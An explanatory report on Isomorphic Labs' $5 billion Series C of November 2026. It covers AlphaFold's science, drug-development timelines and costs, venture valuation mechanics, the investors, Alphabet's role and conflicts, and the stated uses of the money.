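# Isomorphic Labs' $5 billion Series C of November 2026

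## What Isomorphic Labs does and how a venture round works

On 17 November 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a London company that designs drugs with artificial intelligence, announced that it had raised $5 billion from private investors in its Series C round. Two American venture capital firms, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital, co-led the round. None of the company's drugs has yet entered human trials, and Isomorphic Labs (2026) said the money would help bring the first ones to that stage.

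### A company that grew out of AlphaFold

Isomorphic began as an idea inside DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Colin Murdoch, Isomorphic's first president, said in an interview (Isomorphic Labs, 2024) that DeepMind's staff were considering which industries could use AlphaFold, their program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Biotechnology and pharmaceuticals seemed the best fit, so they took the idea to Alphabet's leaders. In November 2021 Alphabet set up a separate, for-profit company. *DeepMind spins out new Alphabet company focused on drug discovery* (Kahn, 2021) reported that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, would lead it "in its initial phase".

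Hassabis explained the company's name in its founding post (Isomorphic Labs, 2021). In mathematics, an isomorphism is a mapping between two things that have the same structure, and he suspected that biology and information science share an underlying structure. He also thought biology was too messy for neat equations and therefore a good subject for AI.

The initial phase has lasted five years so far, and Hassabis is still chief executive of Isomorphic while heading Google DeepMind (formerly DeepMind). In 2024 he and his colleague John Jumper shared half of the Nobel prize in chemistry for their work on protein structures. Because Hassabis has two jobs, much of the work falls to Isomorphic's president. Max Jaderberg took that post on 1 January 2026, and with it the day-to-day running of the business (Isomorphic Labs, 2025). He had been with the company from the start, most recently as chief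 AI officer. His background is in machine learning rather than medicine: he led a research team at DeepMind and worked on AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. When he was appointed, Isomorphic had more than 300 employees in London, Lausanne and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

### What AlphaFold predicts

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein. A protein is a chain of small units called amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which determines what can attach to it and where. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids from a gene quite easily, but working out the shape is much harder. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, wrote that it takes months to years for a single protein. Experimenters had by then solved the structures of about 100,000 distinct proteins, while billions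 of protein sequences were known. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, reported that experimental structures covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins.

AlphaFold 2, which Jumper and colleagues described, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence alone. It starts by lining up the sequence with those of related proteins. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. From many such pairs, the network estimates where amino acids are relative to each other and converts the estimates into positions for the atoms. It then feeds the result back through itself several times to refine it.

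DeepMind entered the system in CASP14, a 2020 contest in which teams predicted protein structures that experimenters had solved but not yet made public. Its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 ångströms. The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

This was a great help to biologists, but a drug designer needs to know how a particular molecule would sit in a protein, as well as the protein's shape. Google DeepMind and Isomorphic built AlphaFold 3 together to predict that, and Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) explain how it works in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*. The user supplies the protein's sequence and the small molecule's chemical formula, and the model predicts the position of every atom in the pair. It can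 do the same for proteins with DNA, RNA or other proteins. Its last stage, unlike AlphaFold 2's, starts from randomly scattered atoms and removes the randomness step by step, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture.

Abramson and colleagues tested AlphaFold 3 on 428 known pairs of protein and small molecule. They counted a prediction as correct if the small molecule lay, roughly speaking, within 2 ångströms of its true position. AlphaFold 3 did far better than Vina, a standard program for fitting molecules into proteins, even though only Vina was given the protein's solved shape. Chemists who can see the fit on a screen can decide which part of a molecule to change before anyone spends weeks making it.

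AlphaFold 3 has limits that matter for drug design. In the same test, it got the handedness of a molecule wrong in 4.4% of cases, and a molecule and its mirror image can behave quite differently in the body. It also predicts static structures for molecules that move. Cereblon, the protein to which thalidomide binds, is open when empty and closes around a drug, but AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form in both cases.

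Even a perfect structure prediction would leave most of the work of designing a drug undone. "A structure prediction is not a medicine", Isomorphic Labs acknowledges on its website. A medicine also has to change what its target does, leave similar molecules alone, and alter the course of a disease safely. The company tries to meet these requirements with a proprietary set of models called the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE. Among other things, IsoDDE estimates binding affinity, which is how tightly a drug holds on to its target.

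### From target to approval

Making a drug starts with choosing a target, the molecule in the body that the drug should act on. Chemists then look for a compound that acts on the target and modify it until it is potent, selective and stable enough to test as a candidate drug. In written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, Isomorphic Labs said this process takes the industry six years on average and that AI could compress it "to months". The company gave the committee no example from its own programmes.

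The developer next runs preclinical tests in the laboratory and in animals, typically at least two species. Before testing the drug in people, the developer has to file an application with a regulator, called an Investigational New Drug application (IND) in the United States and a Clinical Trial Application in Europe. The Scientist's *Understanding the Drug Development Process* lists its contents as data on toxicity and efficacy, details of manufacturing, and a plan for the trial. The drug then goes through three phases of human trials, after which the regulator reviews the whole file.

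*Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates the time and money each stage takes, using American data from 2000 to 2018. The months in the table run from the start of one stage to the start of the next, because stages overlap. The costs are cash spending on one successful drug, in 2018 dollars.

| Stage | Main purpose | Patients per trial | Months | Cost ($ million) |
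|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preclinical | Safety in the laboratory and in animals | none | 31 | 11.8 |
| Phase 1 | Safety and dose in people | 51 | 17 | 7.1 |
| Phase 2 | Early signs of benefit | 235 | 27 | 21.0 |
| Phase 3 | Benefit in large groups | 630 | 26 | 89.3 |
| Regulator's review | Decision on approval | none | 16 | 2.6 |

The months add up to 117, a little under ten years, with about seven of those years running from the first human trial onwards. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) gives a longer, more recent figure for that part alone, a median of ten years in 2025. IQVIA, which sells data and trial services to drug companies, blames slow patient enrolment, long trials and gaps between trials. The median varies from year to year. Applied Clinical Trials (2026), a trade magazine, quotes the same series at 9.7 years for 2023 and 8.9 for 2024.

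Development time also varies by field of medicine. Isomorphic's own programmes are in cancer and immunology. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that a cancer drug takes about 100 months from the start of phase 1 to approval, and a drug that acts on the immune system about 76.

The years that AI design might save would therefore come mostly before human trials begin. A drug that entered trials in 2027 and moved at the 2025 median pace would reach approval in about 2037, no matter how quickly AI designed it. Better molecules could still help during trials if fewer of them failed, but only the trials can establish that.

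Failure is also the main reason cost estimates vary so much. Sertkaya and colleagues estimated that one successful drug costs $173 million in cash, including studies after approval. Including the cost of drugs that fail raises the figure to $516 million. Adding the return investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited, at 11% a year, raises it to $879 million.

*Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) makes both adjustments for 38 drugs that US regulators approved in 2019. The median estimated cost was $708 million, but a few very expensive drugs raised the mean to $1.31 billion. Leaving out two of them cut the mean to $950 million.

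Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* gives the highest recent figure, an average of $2.67 billion per drug in 2025 across 20 large companies, including the cost of failures. Deloitte calculates this from the companies' total research spending and the number of drugs in their late-stage pipelines, so the figure rises when spending rises or the number of drugs falls, and both happened in 2025. At that rate $5 billion would pay for fewer than two drugs, compared with nearly ten at Sertkaya and colleagues' estimate of $516 million, which isn't adjusted for inflation since 2018. Neither figure is a forecast for Isomorphic, which has never taken a drug through a trial.

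Isomorphic Labs is still in the first row of the table. It reported "positive preclinical results" from its own and partnered programmes. Outsiders have no molecule to assess, because the company released no data with this statement and did not say which candidate it would test first or when (MoveTheNeedle.news, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach*, 2026).

The timetable for the first trials has also become vaguer. In January, Hassabis said he expected them by the end of 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks*). In November he would not give Bloomberg a new target, saying only that regulatory submissions were on track and that the company would have more to announce in 2027.

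### How a private round works

A company with no product to sell needs outside money throughout those years. Isomorphic has some income from partners, but like most young drug companies it raises the bulk of its money by selling shares. Because it is private, it sells them in occasional rounds to a small number of investors at a negotiated price, whereas a company on the stock market can sell shares to anyone at a price that changes by the minute. The rounds are customarily called Series A, then Series B, then Series C.

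One investor, or sometimes two, leads the round. The lead studies the company, negotiates the price and terms, and usually puts in a large share of the money. It often gets a board seat. Other investors then join on the same terms, generally after less investigation, so the number of investors doesn't show how many judged the price independently.

Alder, a company invented for this example, has 8 million shares. Its founders and staff own 6 million (75%) and an early investor owns 2 million (25%). Alder needs $10 million, and a new lead investor agrees that the company is worth $40 million before the investment. This is the pre-money valuation. Dividing it by 8 million shares gives a price of $5 a share, so Alder issues 2 million new shares to raise the $10 million. It now has 10 million shares, worth $50 million at $5 each. This is the post-money valuation, which always equals the pre-money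 valuation plus the new cash.

The new investors own 20% of Alder. The founders and staff still have their 6 million shares, but these now make up 60% of the company instead of 75%, which investors call dilution. Dilution isn't a loss in itself, since the shares are still worth $30 million at the agreed price and the company has $10 million more in the bank. The early investor's stake falls from 25% to 20% unless it joins the round. To stay at 25%, it would have to buy a quarter of the new shares for $2.5 million.

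The share of the company that new investors get depends on whether the reported valuation is pre-money or post-money. A newspaper report that Alder raised $10 million "at a $50 million valuation" would mean that the new investors got 20% if the figure is post-money, but one sixth if it is pre-money. Isomorphic has not disclosed either valuation, and the figure of about $50 billion comes from press reports.

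A valuation can also mislead because venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which carry rights that the ordinary shares of founders and staff lack. The most important is normally the right to get their money back first if someone buys the company or it closes down. Suppose that only Alder's new investors hold such shares, and a buyer pays $20 million for the whole company. Their fifth would be worth $4 million, but they use their preference to take back the $10 million they invested. That leaves $10 million for everyone else. The founders and staff get $7.5 million of it, instead of the $12 million they would have received if all shares were treated equally. If the buyer pays $200 million, the new investors do better by converting to ordinary shares and collecting their fifth, $40 million.

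Alder's post-money valuation applies the price of a share with downside protection to 8 million shares without any. Fifty million dollars is therefore more than all the shares are worth together, by an amount that depends on the terms. Isomorphic's announcement gives no share price or terms, so outsiders can't make this correction for its round.

The announcement describes the round as "oversubscribed", meaning that investors offered more money than the company agreed to take. If Alder had set out to raise $10 million and received offers of $14 million, its round would have been oversubscribed by $4 million. Oversubscription implies real demand at the agreed price, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. A company chooses its own target, and a modest one is easier to exceed. Investors who expect to receive only part of what they request also have a reason to request more than they want.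 Isomorphic Labs did not say how much it declined, so the excess could have been $100 million or $10 billion. The investors may well have seen laboratory results that the public has not, but oversubscription is not evidence of what those results showed.

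## Who invested and how the round came together

News of the round came out in three steps over 40 days. On 8 October 2026, Bloomberg reported that Isomorphic was in early talks with investors at a valuation of $40 billion to $50 billion. Its sources did not give the size of the round or name potential investors (Deutscher, *Alphabet spinoff Isomorphic Labs reportedly raising funding at up to $50B valuation*, 2026).

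On 4 November Bloomberg put the round at about $5 billion and the valuation at about $50 billion. Dina (2026), in *Isomorphic Labs valuation could hit $50bn in a $5bn funding round*, reported the sources' warning that the deal had not closed and the details could change. Two days before that report, Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, had told a Bloomberg conference in London that the company's drug work was still preclinical and in its "first innings". Dina also quotes him as saying "Our hypothesis has been proven", a strong claim given that no patient had yet taken one of the company's drugs.

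Isomorphic announced the round on 17 November. It confirmed the $5 billion and left out the valuation.

Bloomberg's reporting on the previous round had also been accurate. On 8 May, Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs to Raise $2 Billion in Funding* (2026) reported that unnamed people expected the venture firm Thrive Capital to lead a round of more than $2 billion, with Alphabet taking part. Isomorphic announced such a round four days later. This is a reason to take the reported Series C valuation seriously, though people close to a negotiation sometimes gain from seeing a high number in the press, and the price could have changed in the 13 days before the Series C was announced.

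### Three rounds in twenty months

Isomorphic first took money from investors outside Alphabet in 2025. *DeepMind spinout Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1bn* (Pratty, 2026) dates that round to May 2025, but Isomorphic announced it on 31 March, and the company-data website Endole lists a filing for new shares issued the same day. The table shows the investors that Isomorphic or the press has named for each round.

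| Round | Date | Amount | Lead | Other named investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | March 2025 | $600 million | Thrive Capital | Alphabet, GV |
| Series B | May 2026 | $2.1 billion | Thrive Capital | Alphabet, GV, CapitalG, MGX, Temasek, UK Sovereign AI Fund |
| Series C | November 2026 | $5 billion | Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital | Andreessen Horowitz, Alphabet, GV, CapitalG, Thrive Capital, MGX, Temasek, UK Sovereign AI Fund |

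Pratty has GV leading the first round jointly with Thrive, whereas Quartz (2026) names Thrive alone.

The three rounds add up to $7.7 billion, some of which is Alphabet's own money, though Isomorphic has never said how much. Three of the ten named investors in the Series C are Alphabet itself, its venture arm GV and its growth fund CapitalG. R&D World called the total after the Series B "outside capital", but that phrase doesn't describe all of the $7.7 billion.

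### The venture firms

The co-leads, Greenoaks and Sequoia, were new investors in the company, as was the American venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In the announcement, Greenoaks founder Neil Mehta described drug discovery as "an optimization challenge of almost infinite scale" and said that Isomorphic's systems could predict complex biological behaviour "with remarkable accuracy". Konstantine Buhler, a partner at Sequoia, called the company's work "foundational technology for the future of medicine" and spoke of a growing portfolio of drug candidates. The announcement included no statement from Andreessen Horowitz.

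Thrive Capital, also American, led the first two rounds and took part in the third. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced the Series B in May, Thrive's founder, Joshua Kushner, said its "conviction in the team has only deepened" over the past year. According to Quartz, Hassabis told Bloomberg at the time that the company had deliberately gone back to a familiar backer, and mentioned time and discretion among his reasons. But six months later the company brought in three new venture firms, along with other investors it has not named.

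These investors' statements are of little use for judging the company. As is normal in a press release, none of the investors named a molecule, a target or an experimental result, and none explained the price.

### The state-backed investors

MGX, from Abu Dhabi, and Temasek, from Singapore, first invested in the Series B and invested again in the Series C. Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) describes the investors that joined in May as sovereign wealth funds, which invest a state's money. Neither announcement includes a statement from MGX or Temasek.

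The British government's Sovereign AI Fund was a month old when it joined the Series B. The fund has £500 million (about $675 million), according to Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026), and Isomorphic was the third company in which it bought shares. In the UK Government's *Government's Sovereign AI invests in British-founded AI company*, officials declined to say how much the fund invested because such figures are "commercially sensitive". They said it typically invests between £1 million and £10 million, though every company's circumstances differ.

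If the fund kept to that range, it invested at most about $13.5 million, or 0.6% of the Series B. The same sum would buy less than 0.03% of the company at a $50 billion valuation. All the fund's money together would have covered less than a third of the Series B. The fund invested again in November, and again the amount was not published.

The government has not published the terms either. Its announcement includes no specific conditions, such as a promise by Isomorphic to keep its headquarters in London, hire a certain number of people or give the National Health Service better prices. It says only in general terms that all the companies the fund supports have "a meaningful presence" in the UK and are set to create jobs there.

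Liz Kendall, the science and technology secretary, defended the investment by saying that AI might cut years from drug development. Joséphine Kant, who runs the fund's venture investments, said that Isomorphic's team "deserve a country willing to match their ambition". The Stack put the obvious objection in its headline, *UK government's "pre-seed to growth" fund invests in Google-owned AI lab*. The government had set up the fund to help young British companies grow, and a subsidiary of one of the richest companies in the world does not lack backers. One reply is that British taxpayers should own part of whatever comes out of DeepMind's work in London, but a holding of the usual size would be too small to earn them much or give ministers any say in the company's direction.

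The British stake is very weak evidence about the price, because the fund wants jobs and a domestic AI industry as well as a return, and it joined two rounds that other investors led.

### Alphabet's several roles

Alphabet founded Isomorphic Labs, paid for its early years and has invested in all three of its funding rounds. Isomorphic described Alphabet's part in the Series C as "continued significant investment" but did not give a figure. In May, Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president and chief investment officer, called Isomorphic's progress "extraordinary" and its trajectory "encouraging".

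Alphabet could have provided the $5 billion by itself. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it filed with American regulators for the three months to June, lists $242 billion in cash and securities it could readily sell. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on data centres and other capital projects in the third quarter, or about $5 billion every nine days.

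So Alphabet chose to share the cost, as it has elsewhere. Isomorphic and the robotaxi company Waymo both belong to Alphabet's Other Bets division, which lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Hong writes that Waymo is relying more on outside investors and lenders to pay for its growth. Outside money limits how much Alphabet's shareholders have to put into ventures that are years from a profit. Outside investors also set a price for a venture's shares, which is useful to a company that pays its staff partly in shares. Alphabet has not said which of these reasons mattered for Isomorphic.

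Alphabet may also supply Isomorphic's computing. Training and running large AI models takes a great deal of computing power, which Alphabet rents out through Google Cloud. Hassabis told Bloomberg that Isomorphic has "very secure compute pipelines", Dina reported on the day of the announcement. Neither of this year's funding announcements names a supplier. If it is Google, part of the investors' money will go to Alphabet as fees.

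Fortune (2026) raised a similar worry about Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. Alphabet has invested in Anthropic, which has committed to buying at least five gigawatts of computing capacity from Google Cloud. The investment helps pay for the purchases, and the purchases increase the cloud revenue that Alphabet reports to investors.

This problem should not arise with Isomorphic as long as Alphabet consolidates the company, meaning it adds Isomorphic's revenue, costs, assets and debts to its own as though the two were one business. Alphabet removes dealings between group companies from its consolidated accounts, so a payment from Isomorphic to Google Cloud would add nothing to the group's total revenue. Isomorphic's outside shareholders have more reason to care about such payments, because if Isomorphic pays too much for computing, they bear part of the cost and Alphabet gets all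 of the benefit.

### How much of the company Alphabet owns

Neither Alphabet nor Isomorphic disclosed the size of Alphabet's stake when they announced this year's rounds. Alphabet's accounts contain some indirect evidence about whether it still controls Isomorphic and how much of the money came from outside investors.

Under American accounting rules, a parent normally consolidates a company if it holds more than half of the votes. When votes don't settle the matter, consolidation depends on who directs the company's most important activities and who stands to gain or lose from them. *Item 1. Business* in Alphabet's annual report for 2025 includes Isomorphic under Other Bets, which suggests that Alphabet was still consolidating it at the start of 2026.

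The Series C alone is unlikely to have reduced Alphabet's stake below half. If the reported $50 billion is a post-money valuation, the new shares make up 10% of the company. Alphabet would then still own more than half if it had held at least 56% beforehand and bought none of the new shares. It did buy some, so the threshold is lower. Outsiders don't know how far the first two rounds had diluted Alphabet's stake, so its majority ownership is only a reasonable guess.

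The accounts also have a line for money that Alphabet's group receives by selling shares in companies it consolidates. This line should include only what outsiders paid, because purchases by Alphabet itself, and by GV and CapitalG if Alphabet consolidates them, just move cash within the group. Alphabet reported $400 million for the first half of 2025, all of it in the first quarter, when Isomorphic raised its $600 million. It reported $558 million for the second quarter of 2026, when Isomorphic announced its $2.1 billion.

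If all of this money went to Isomorphic and investors paid promptly, outsiders would have provided two thirds of the first round but only 27% of the Series B. Alphabet, Isomorphic's parent company, and its funds would have provided the rest of the Series B, about $1.5 billion, even though the round appeared to show confidence from investors in Abu Dhabi, Singapore, London and New York.

The calculation could easily be wrong, because Alphabet does not name the companies behind the figures and investors may have paid for the Series B in instalments, some of them after June. Endole lists a second Isomorphic share issue on 31 August 2025, five months after the first, which suggests the company has issued shares in stages before. Waymo announced a $16 billion round in February 2026, but the same line in Alphabet's accounts came to only $3.2 billion for that quarter. Either Alphabet paid for most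 of Waymo's round or much of the money came later, and either could also be true of Isomorphic.

Alphabet has not yet reported results for the fourth quarter, which includes the Series C. If the line rises by several billion dollars, outside investors probably paid for most of the round. A small figure would be harder to interpret, for the reasons just given.

### How far outsiders set the price

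Alphabet's participation in the round does not test Isomorphic's valuation, because Alphabet is not free to walk away. It already owns a large part of the company, it has supported the company since 2021, and a failed round would embarrass it.

Whether Alphabet wants a high price depends on how much of the round it buys. In an invented example, it owns 80% of Isomorphic before a $5 billion round. If it also buys 80% of the new shares, it still owns 80% of the company afterward, whatever the price. If it buys only 20% of them, it ends up with 74% at a post-money valuation of $50 billion but 68% at $25 billion. If outsiders pay for most of the round, Alphabet wants a high price, but the outsiders have a lot of money at stake and a motive to bargain hard. If Alphabet pays for most of it, it has little reason to care about the price, which could be generous without costing anyone very much.

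Higher reported earnings are probably not a reason, for now, for Alphabet to want a high price for Isomorphic. When a private company that it does not control sells shares at a higher price, Alphabet usually marks up its own holding and counts the increase as profit. Such gains came to $77.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, far more than it earned from its operations. Sales of shares in a company that it consolidates do not count as profit, so Alphabet added the $558 million directly to shareholders' equity. A high price for Isomorphic would therefore not have lifted Alphabet's reported earnings in November. It might if Alphabet later gave up control, since it would then have to revalue the shares that it kept.

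However, outsiders led both 2026 rounds and so negotiated the price, which suggests that Alphabet did not simply pick it for its own subsidiary. The best available evidence is that Greenoaks and Sequoia, two experienced firms, agreed to the terms in November. Neither is among the earlier investors that the company lists, so both had every reason to want a low price, and they could have declined more easily than Alphabet could. Thrive's role in the May round is weaker evidence because the firm had owned shares since 2025, and a higher price would raise the value it could report for them.

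The strength of that evidence depends on how much the co-leads, Greenoaks and Sequoia, invested. A firm that puts in $2 billion of its clients' money will probably examine a company more closely than one that puts in $200 million, and the announcement is consistent with either amount. The co-leads could also reasonably expect Alphabet, which backs Isomorphic, to help if money ran short, keep supplying research, and perhaps one day buy them out. An independent company with the same laboratory results might have sold its shares for less. The price the co-leads accepted covers both Isomorphic's drugs and software and its relationship with Alphabet, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

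### Hassabis's two posts

Hassabis leads both Isomorphic and Google DeepMind, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic to build the most capable AI models. In a 2025 article from the business channel CNBC, NBC Philadelphia called Isomorphic an independent unit of Alphabet but said that his two roles reflect how intertwined it is with DeepMind.

The arrangement has clear advantages for Isomorphic. The company built AlphaFold 3 with DeepMind, and a chief executive who knows what DeepMind is working on can see early what might help Isomorphic design drugs. Many machine-learning researchers would like to work for him. Mehta mentioned "Demis, Max, and the Isomorphic team" when he explained why Greenoaks had invested.

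It also puts Hassabis on both sides of any deal between DeepMind and Isomorphic. If DeepMind develops a better model of how proteins move, somebody has to decide whether Isomorphic gets it before other drug companies and how much it pays. Alphabet owns all of DeepMind but only part of Isomorphic, so these decisions affect Isomorphic's outside shareholders. If they held 20% of Isomorphic, for example, and it overpaid DeepMind by $100 million for a licence, they would lose $20 million to Alphabet. If it underpaid, they would gain at Alphabet's expense.

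Companies usually handle such conflicts by having directors with no interest in the deal approve it. Isomorphic has not said in its funding announcements whether it does this, or whether Greenoaks and Sequoia received board seats that would let them insist on it. The company had two directors in May 2024, according to *Company Overview for ISOMORPHIC LABS LIMITED* from Companies House, the British company register. Hassabis was not one of them, and one gave a Dublin address that Google uses. No outsider had invested by then, and the board may be quite different now.

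The investors paid a very high price for a company whose chief executive, Hassabis, has another demanding job at DeepMind. It helps that Jaderberg has run the business day to day since January. The investors knew about Hassabis's divided time when they invested, and presumably decided that part of his attention, along with DeepMind's research, was worth more than the full attention of another chief executive.

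### What the company has not disclosed

The largest gap in the public record is how the $5 billion divides among the investors. Isomorphic Labs also mentioned "several other new investors" without naming them. They may be ordinary investment funds, but if one is a drug company or a computing supplier, it might have paid partly to win business, and its money would be weaker evidence about the price.

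Isomorphic has also not disclosed the terms of the shares. The new investors may have the same repayment preference as Alder's, or a right to extra shares if the next round is at a lower price. Either would make a valuation of $50 billion easier to accept. The company has not said whether it received the whole sum in November or will receive some of it later, perhaps only after a drug enters trials. Investors in young drug companies often pay in stages. If they are doing so here, Isomorphic has less than $5 billion of new money to spend today.

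## What the company says the money will pay for

Isomorphic Labs has listed what it will do with the $5 billion, but has not said how much it will spend on each item. The table compares the uses the company gave in November with those it gave in May for the $2.1 billion Series B. The last row comes from Dina's report of an interview Hassabis gave Bloomberg about the November round.

| Use | Series B, May 2026 | Series C, November 2026 |
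|---|---|---|
| IsoDDE | Develop it further and deploy it | Continue to mature it |
| Wider biology | Not listed | "New biology", with more advanced models |
| Disease mechanisms | Not listed | A network of research partners |
| Infrastructure | Expand the business globally | Global infrastructure for "AI-led bioengineering" |
| Drug candidates | Speed up and expand the pipeline towards the clinic | Take candidates to trials and build the means to run them |
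| Staff | Hire in AI, engineering, drug design and clinical work | Not listed |
| Types of drug | Not listed | "Pretty much all modalities" |

In May the company planned to expand its existing work by improving its engine, adding drug candidates and hiring more people. The November list adds research into why people fall ill. It no longer mentions hiring, but that means little because every other item needs staff. Much of the $2.1 billion from the Series B is probably still unspent after only six months.

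### Maturing the design engine

IsoDDE proposes molecules, predicts their properties and refines them on a computer before chemists make any, according to Isomorphic Labs' *our tech* web page. Jaderberg told Scientific American that its performance comes from combining computing power, data and algorithms. Developing it further presumably means spending more on AI chip time, laboratory measurements and researchers' salaries.

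Outsiders can't tell which of these matters most. Scientific American also quotes Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at the drug company Takeda, who noted that Isomorphic had tried to get access to drug companies' private data on protein structures, and that nobody outside the company knows how much such data contributed to IsoDDE's results. If the data contributed a lot, Isomorphic may need to spend more on laboratories and data licences than on chips.

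Jaderberg described the engine's progress in a September 2026 article, *Building a new path to make medicines with AI*. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) gave an excited account of it in *哈萨比斯嫡系交卷！AI用几天打穿10的60次方化学宇宙，制药业迎“iPhone时刻”*. In the article's main example, drug designers specified how a molecule should affect a target that Jaderberg called only "Target D", how selective and soluble the molecule should be, and how easily it should enter cells. A software agent then spent two to four days searching for molecules. Its molecules did very well when researchers compared them with reference compounds that had taken human experts three to five years.

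One unnamed target that the company chose itself is weak evidence of a general speed-up. But if the speed-up is real, it affects the budget, because an engine that finishes a search in days creates a lot of laboratory work for the chemists who make the molecules and the biologists who test them.

### Biology beyond the single molecule

A drug can fit its target perfectly and still fail because the target has little to do with the disease. Designing better molecules doesn't address this problem, but two of the new items on the November list might. One is the models of "new biology". The other is the partner network, which is to study "mechanistic disease biology", meaning the chain of causes that leads to an illness.

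In its evidence to the parliamentary committee, Isomorphic Labs said that drugs with human genetic evidence behind them are over 2.5 times more likely to succeed in trials. The company took the figure from a 2024 paper in Nature on genetic evidence and clinical success. The figure is a good reason to study disease biology before choosing a target, but it doesn't show that Isomorphic's models will help it choose good ones.

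The company told the committee that it needs genetic records and single-cell measurements linked to patients' later outcomes. It already uses data from UK Biobank, long-term patient studies, commercial licences, and shared industry projects such as OpenBind. More such data would be an obvious use of the new money.

Isomorphic's announcement doesn't name any members of the partner network. The closest publicly known equivalent is the Virtual Biology Initiative, which aims to collect enough data to train a "virtual cell", a model that predicts how a cell responds to a drug or another change. Biohub, a nonprofit research institute backed by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, runs the initiative and announced a large expansion of it on 7 October 2026, six weeks before the Series C. According to Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational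 data* (2026), Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind and Meta are together investing $300 million. Jaderberg called Isomorphic a founding member and said the task was too big for any single organisation.

Biohub put the initiative's total at $1.8 billion. That includes more than $500 million that the US government already spent on datasets the National Institutes of Health will contribute, so the new commitments are closer to $1.3 billion. The three companies have not published their shares of the $300 million. An equal split would cost Isomorphic $100 million, or 2% of the Series C, and the whole $300 million would be 6%.

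*Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub's $1.8bn AI biology push* (Constantin, 2026) reports that companies that pay get the data a year before everyone else. Isomorphic will share that early access with Meta and DeepMind, and afterwards its competitors can use the same data for free. Any lasting advantage will have to come from what Isomorphic does with the data. The US Department of Energy is spreading its contribution over five years, so the initiative is unlikely to affect the first drugs that Isomorphic tests in people.

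### Infrastructure and new types of drug

The vaguest item is the "global infrastructure" for AI-led bioengineering. It could mean data centres, automated laboratories that make and test IsoDDE's designs, or more offices. Isomorphic hasn't said which, and their costs differ enormously. "Bioengineering" is also a broader term than drug design. The company may be planning products other than medicines, or it may be using a grander name for the same work.

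Hassabis was clearer about the types of drug, telling Bloomberg that the company would move beyond small molecules into "pretty much all modalities", including biologics. But both funding announcements described IsoDDE as already working across modalities, and MoveTheNeedle.news reported that the same platform underlies the company's work on small molecules and biologics. The most likely explanation is that the software is further along than the drug programmes.

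To catch up, Isomorphic would need employees or contractors who know how to make and test antibodies, as well as software. Chemists can make a small molecule in a flask, but manufacturers usually grow an antibody in living cells, purify it and keep it stable in a vial. Safety testing also differs, because many antibodies attach only to the human and monkey forms of their target, and testing those in rats would reveal very little.

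### What is in the pipeline

Hassabis told Bloomberg that Isomorphic has more than 20 programmes under way. He did not say how many are the company's own and how many it runs for partners, who normally pay much of the later cost. He also did not say how far along each one is, and a "programme" can be anything from a target a team started work on last month to a nearly finished drug.

Isomorphic Labs says on its website that its leading in-house programmes in cancer and immunology are "now advancing towards the clinic". It has not named a target or a specific disease for any of them.

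At the WIRED Health conference in 2026, Jaderberg said the company had engineered its molecules to be very potent, so that patients could take lower doses and have fewer side effects, according to *AI-Designed Drugs by a DeepMind Spinoff Are Headed to Human Trials*. A lower dose leaves less of the drug to attach to unintended targets, but it doesn't help with side effects that come from hitting the intended target, which can also be present in healthy tissue.

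Isomorphic is also building what it calls "translational and clinical development infrastructure". Translational research connects laboratory work to patients. It includes choosing a dose and finding biomarkers, measurable signs such as a protein in the blood that show whether a drug is working or who is likely to benefit. Clinical development means designing and running the trials. The company appointed a chief medical officer in 2025 and lists Ben Wolf in that post.

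The size of the clinical organisation Isomorphic needs depends on how far it develops its drugs itself. Nolan (2025), in *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to 'solve all diseases' with AI*, reported that the company aimed to license its own drugs after early trials. The November 2026 announcement mentions no such limit, and the company wants its clinical operation to be "scalable". It may now intend to take some drugs beyond early trials itself, which would be much more expensive.

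### From a chosen molecule to a first dose

After chemists have chosen a molecule, the company needs months or years to show that it is reasonably safe, make it to a high standard, and get permission to test it in people.

Regulators in the United States, Europe and Japan follow common safety-testing guidelines agreed through the International Council for Harmonisation. For a typical small molecule, the developer gives repeated doses to a rodent and to a larger animal, such as a dog, for at least as long as the human trial will last, with a minimum of two weeks for most trials. Pathologists then examine the animals' organs. Separate tests check for DNA damage and for effects on the heart, lungs and nervous system.

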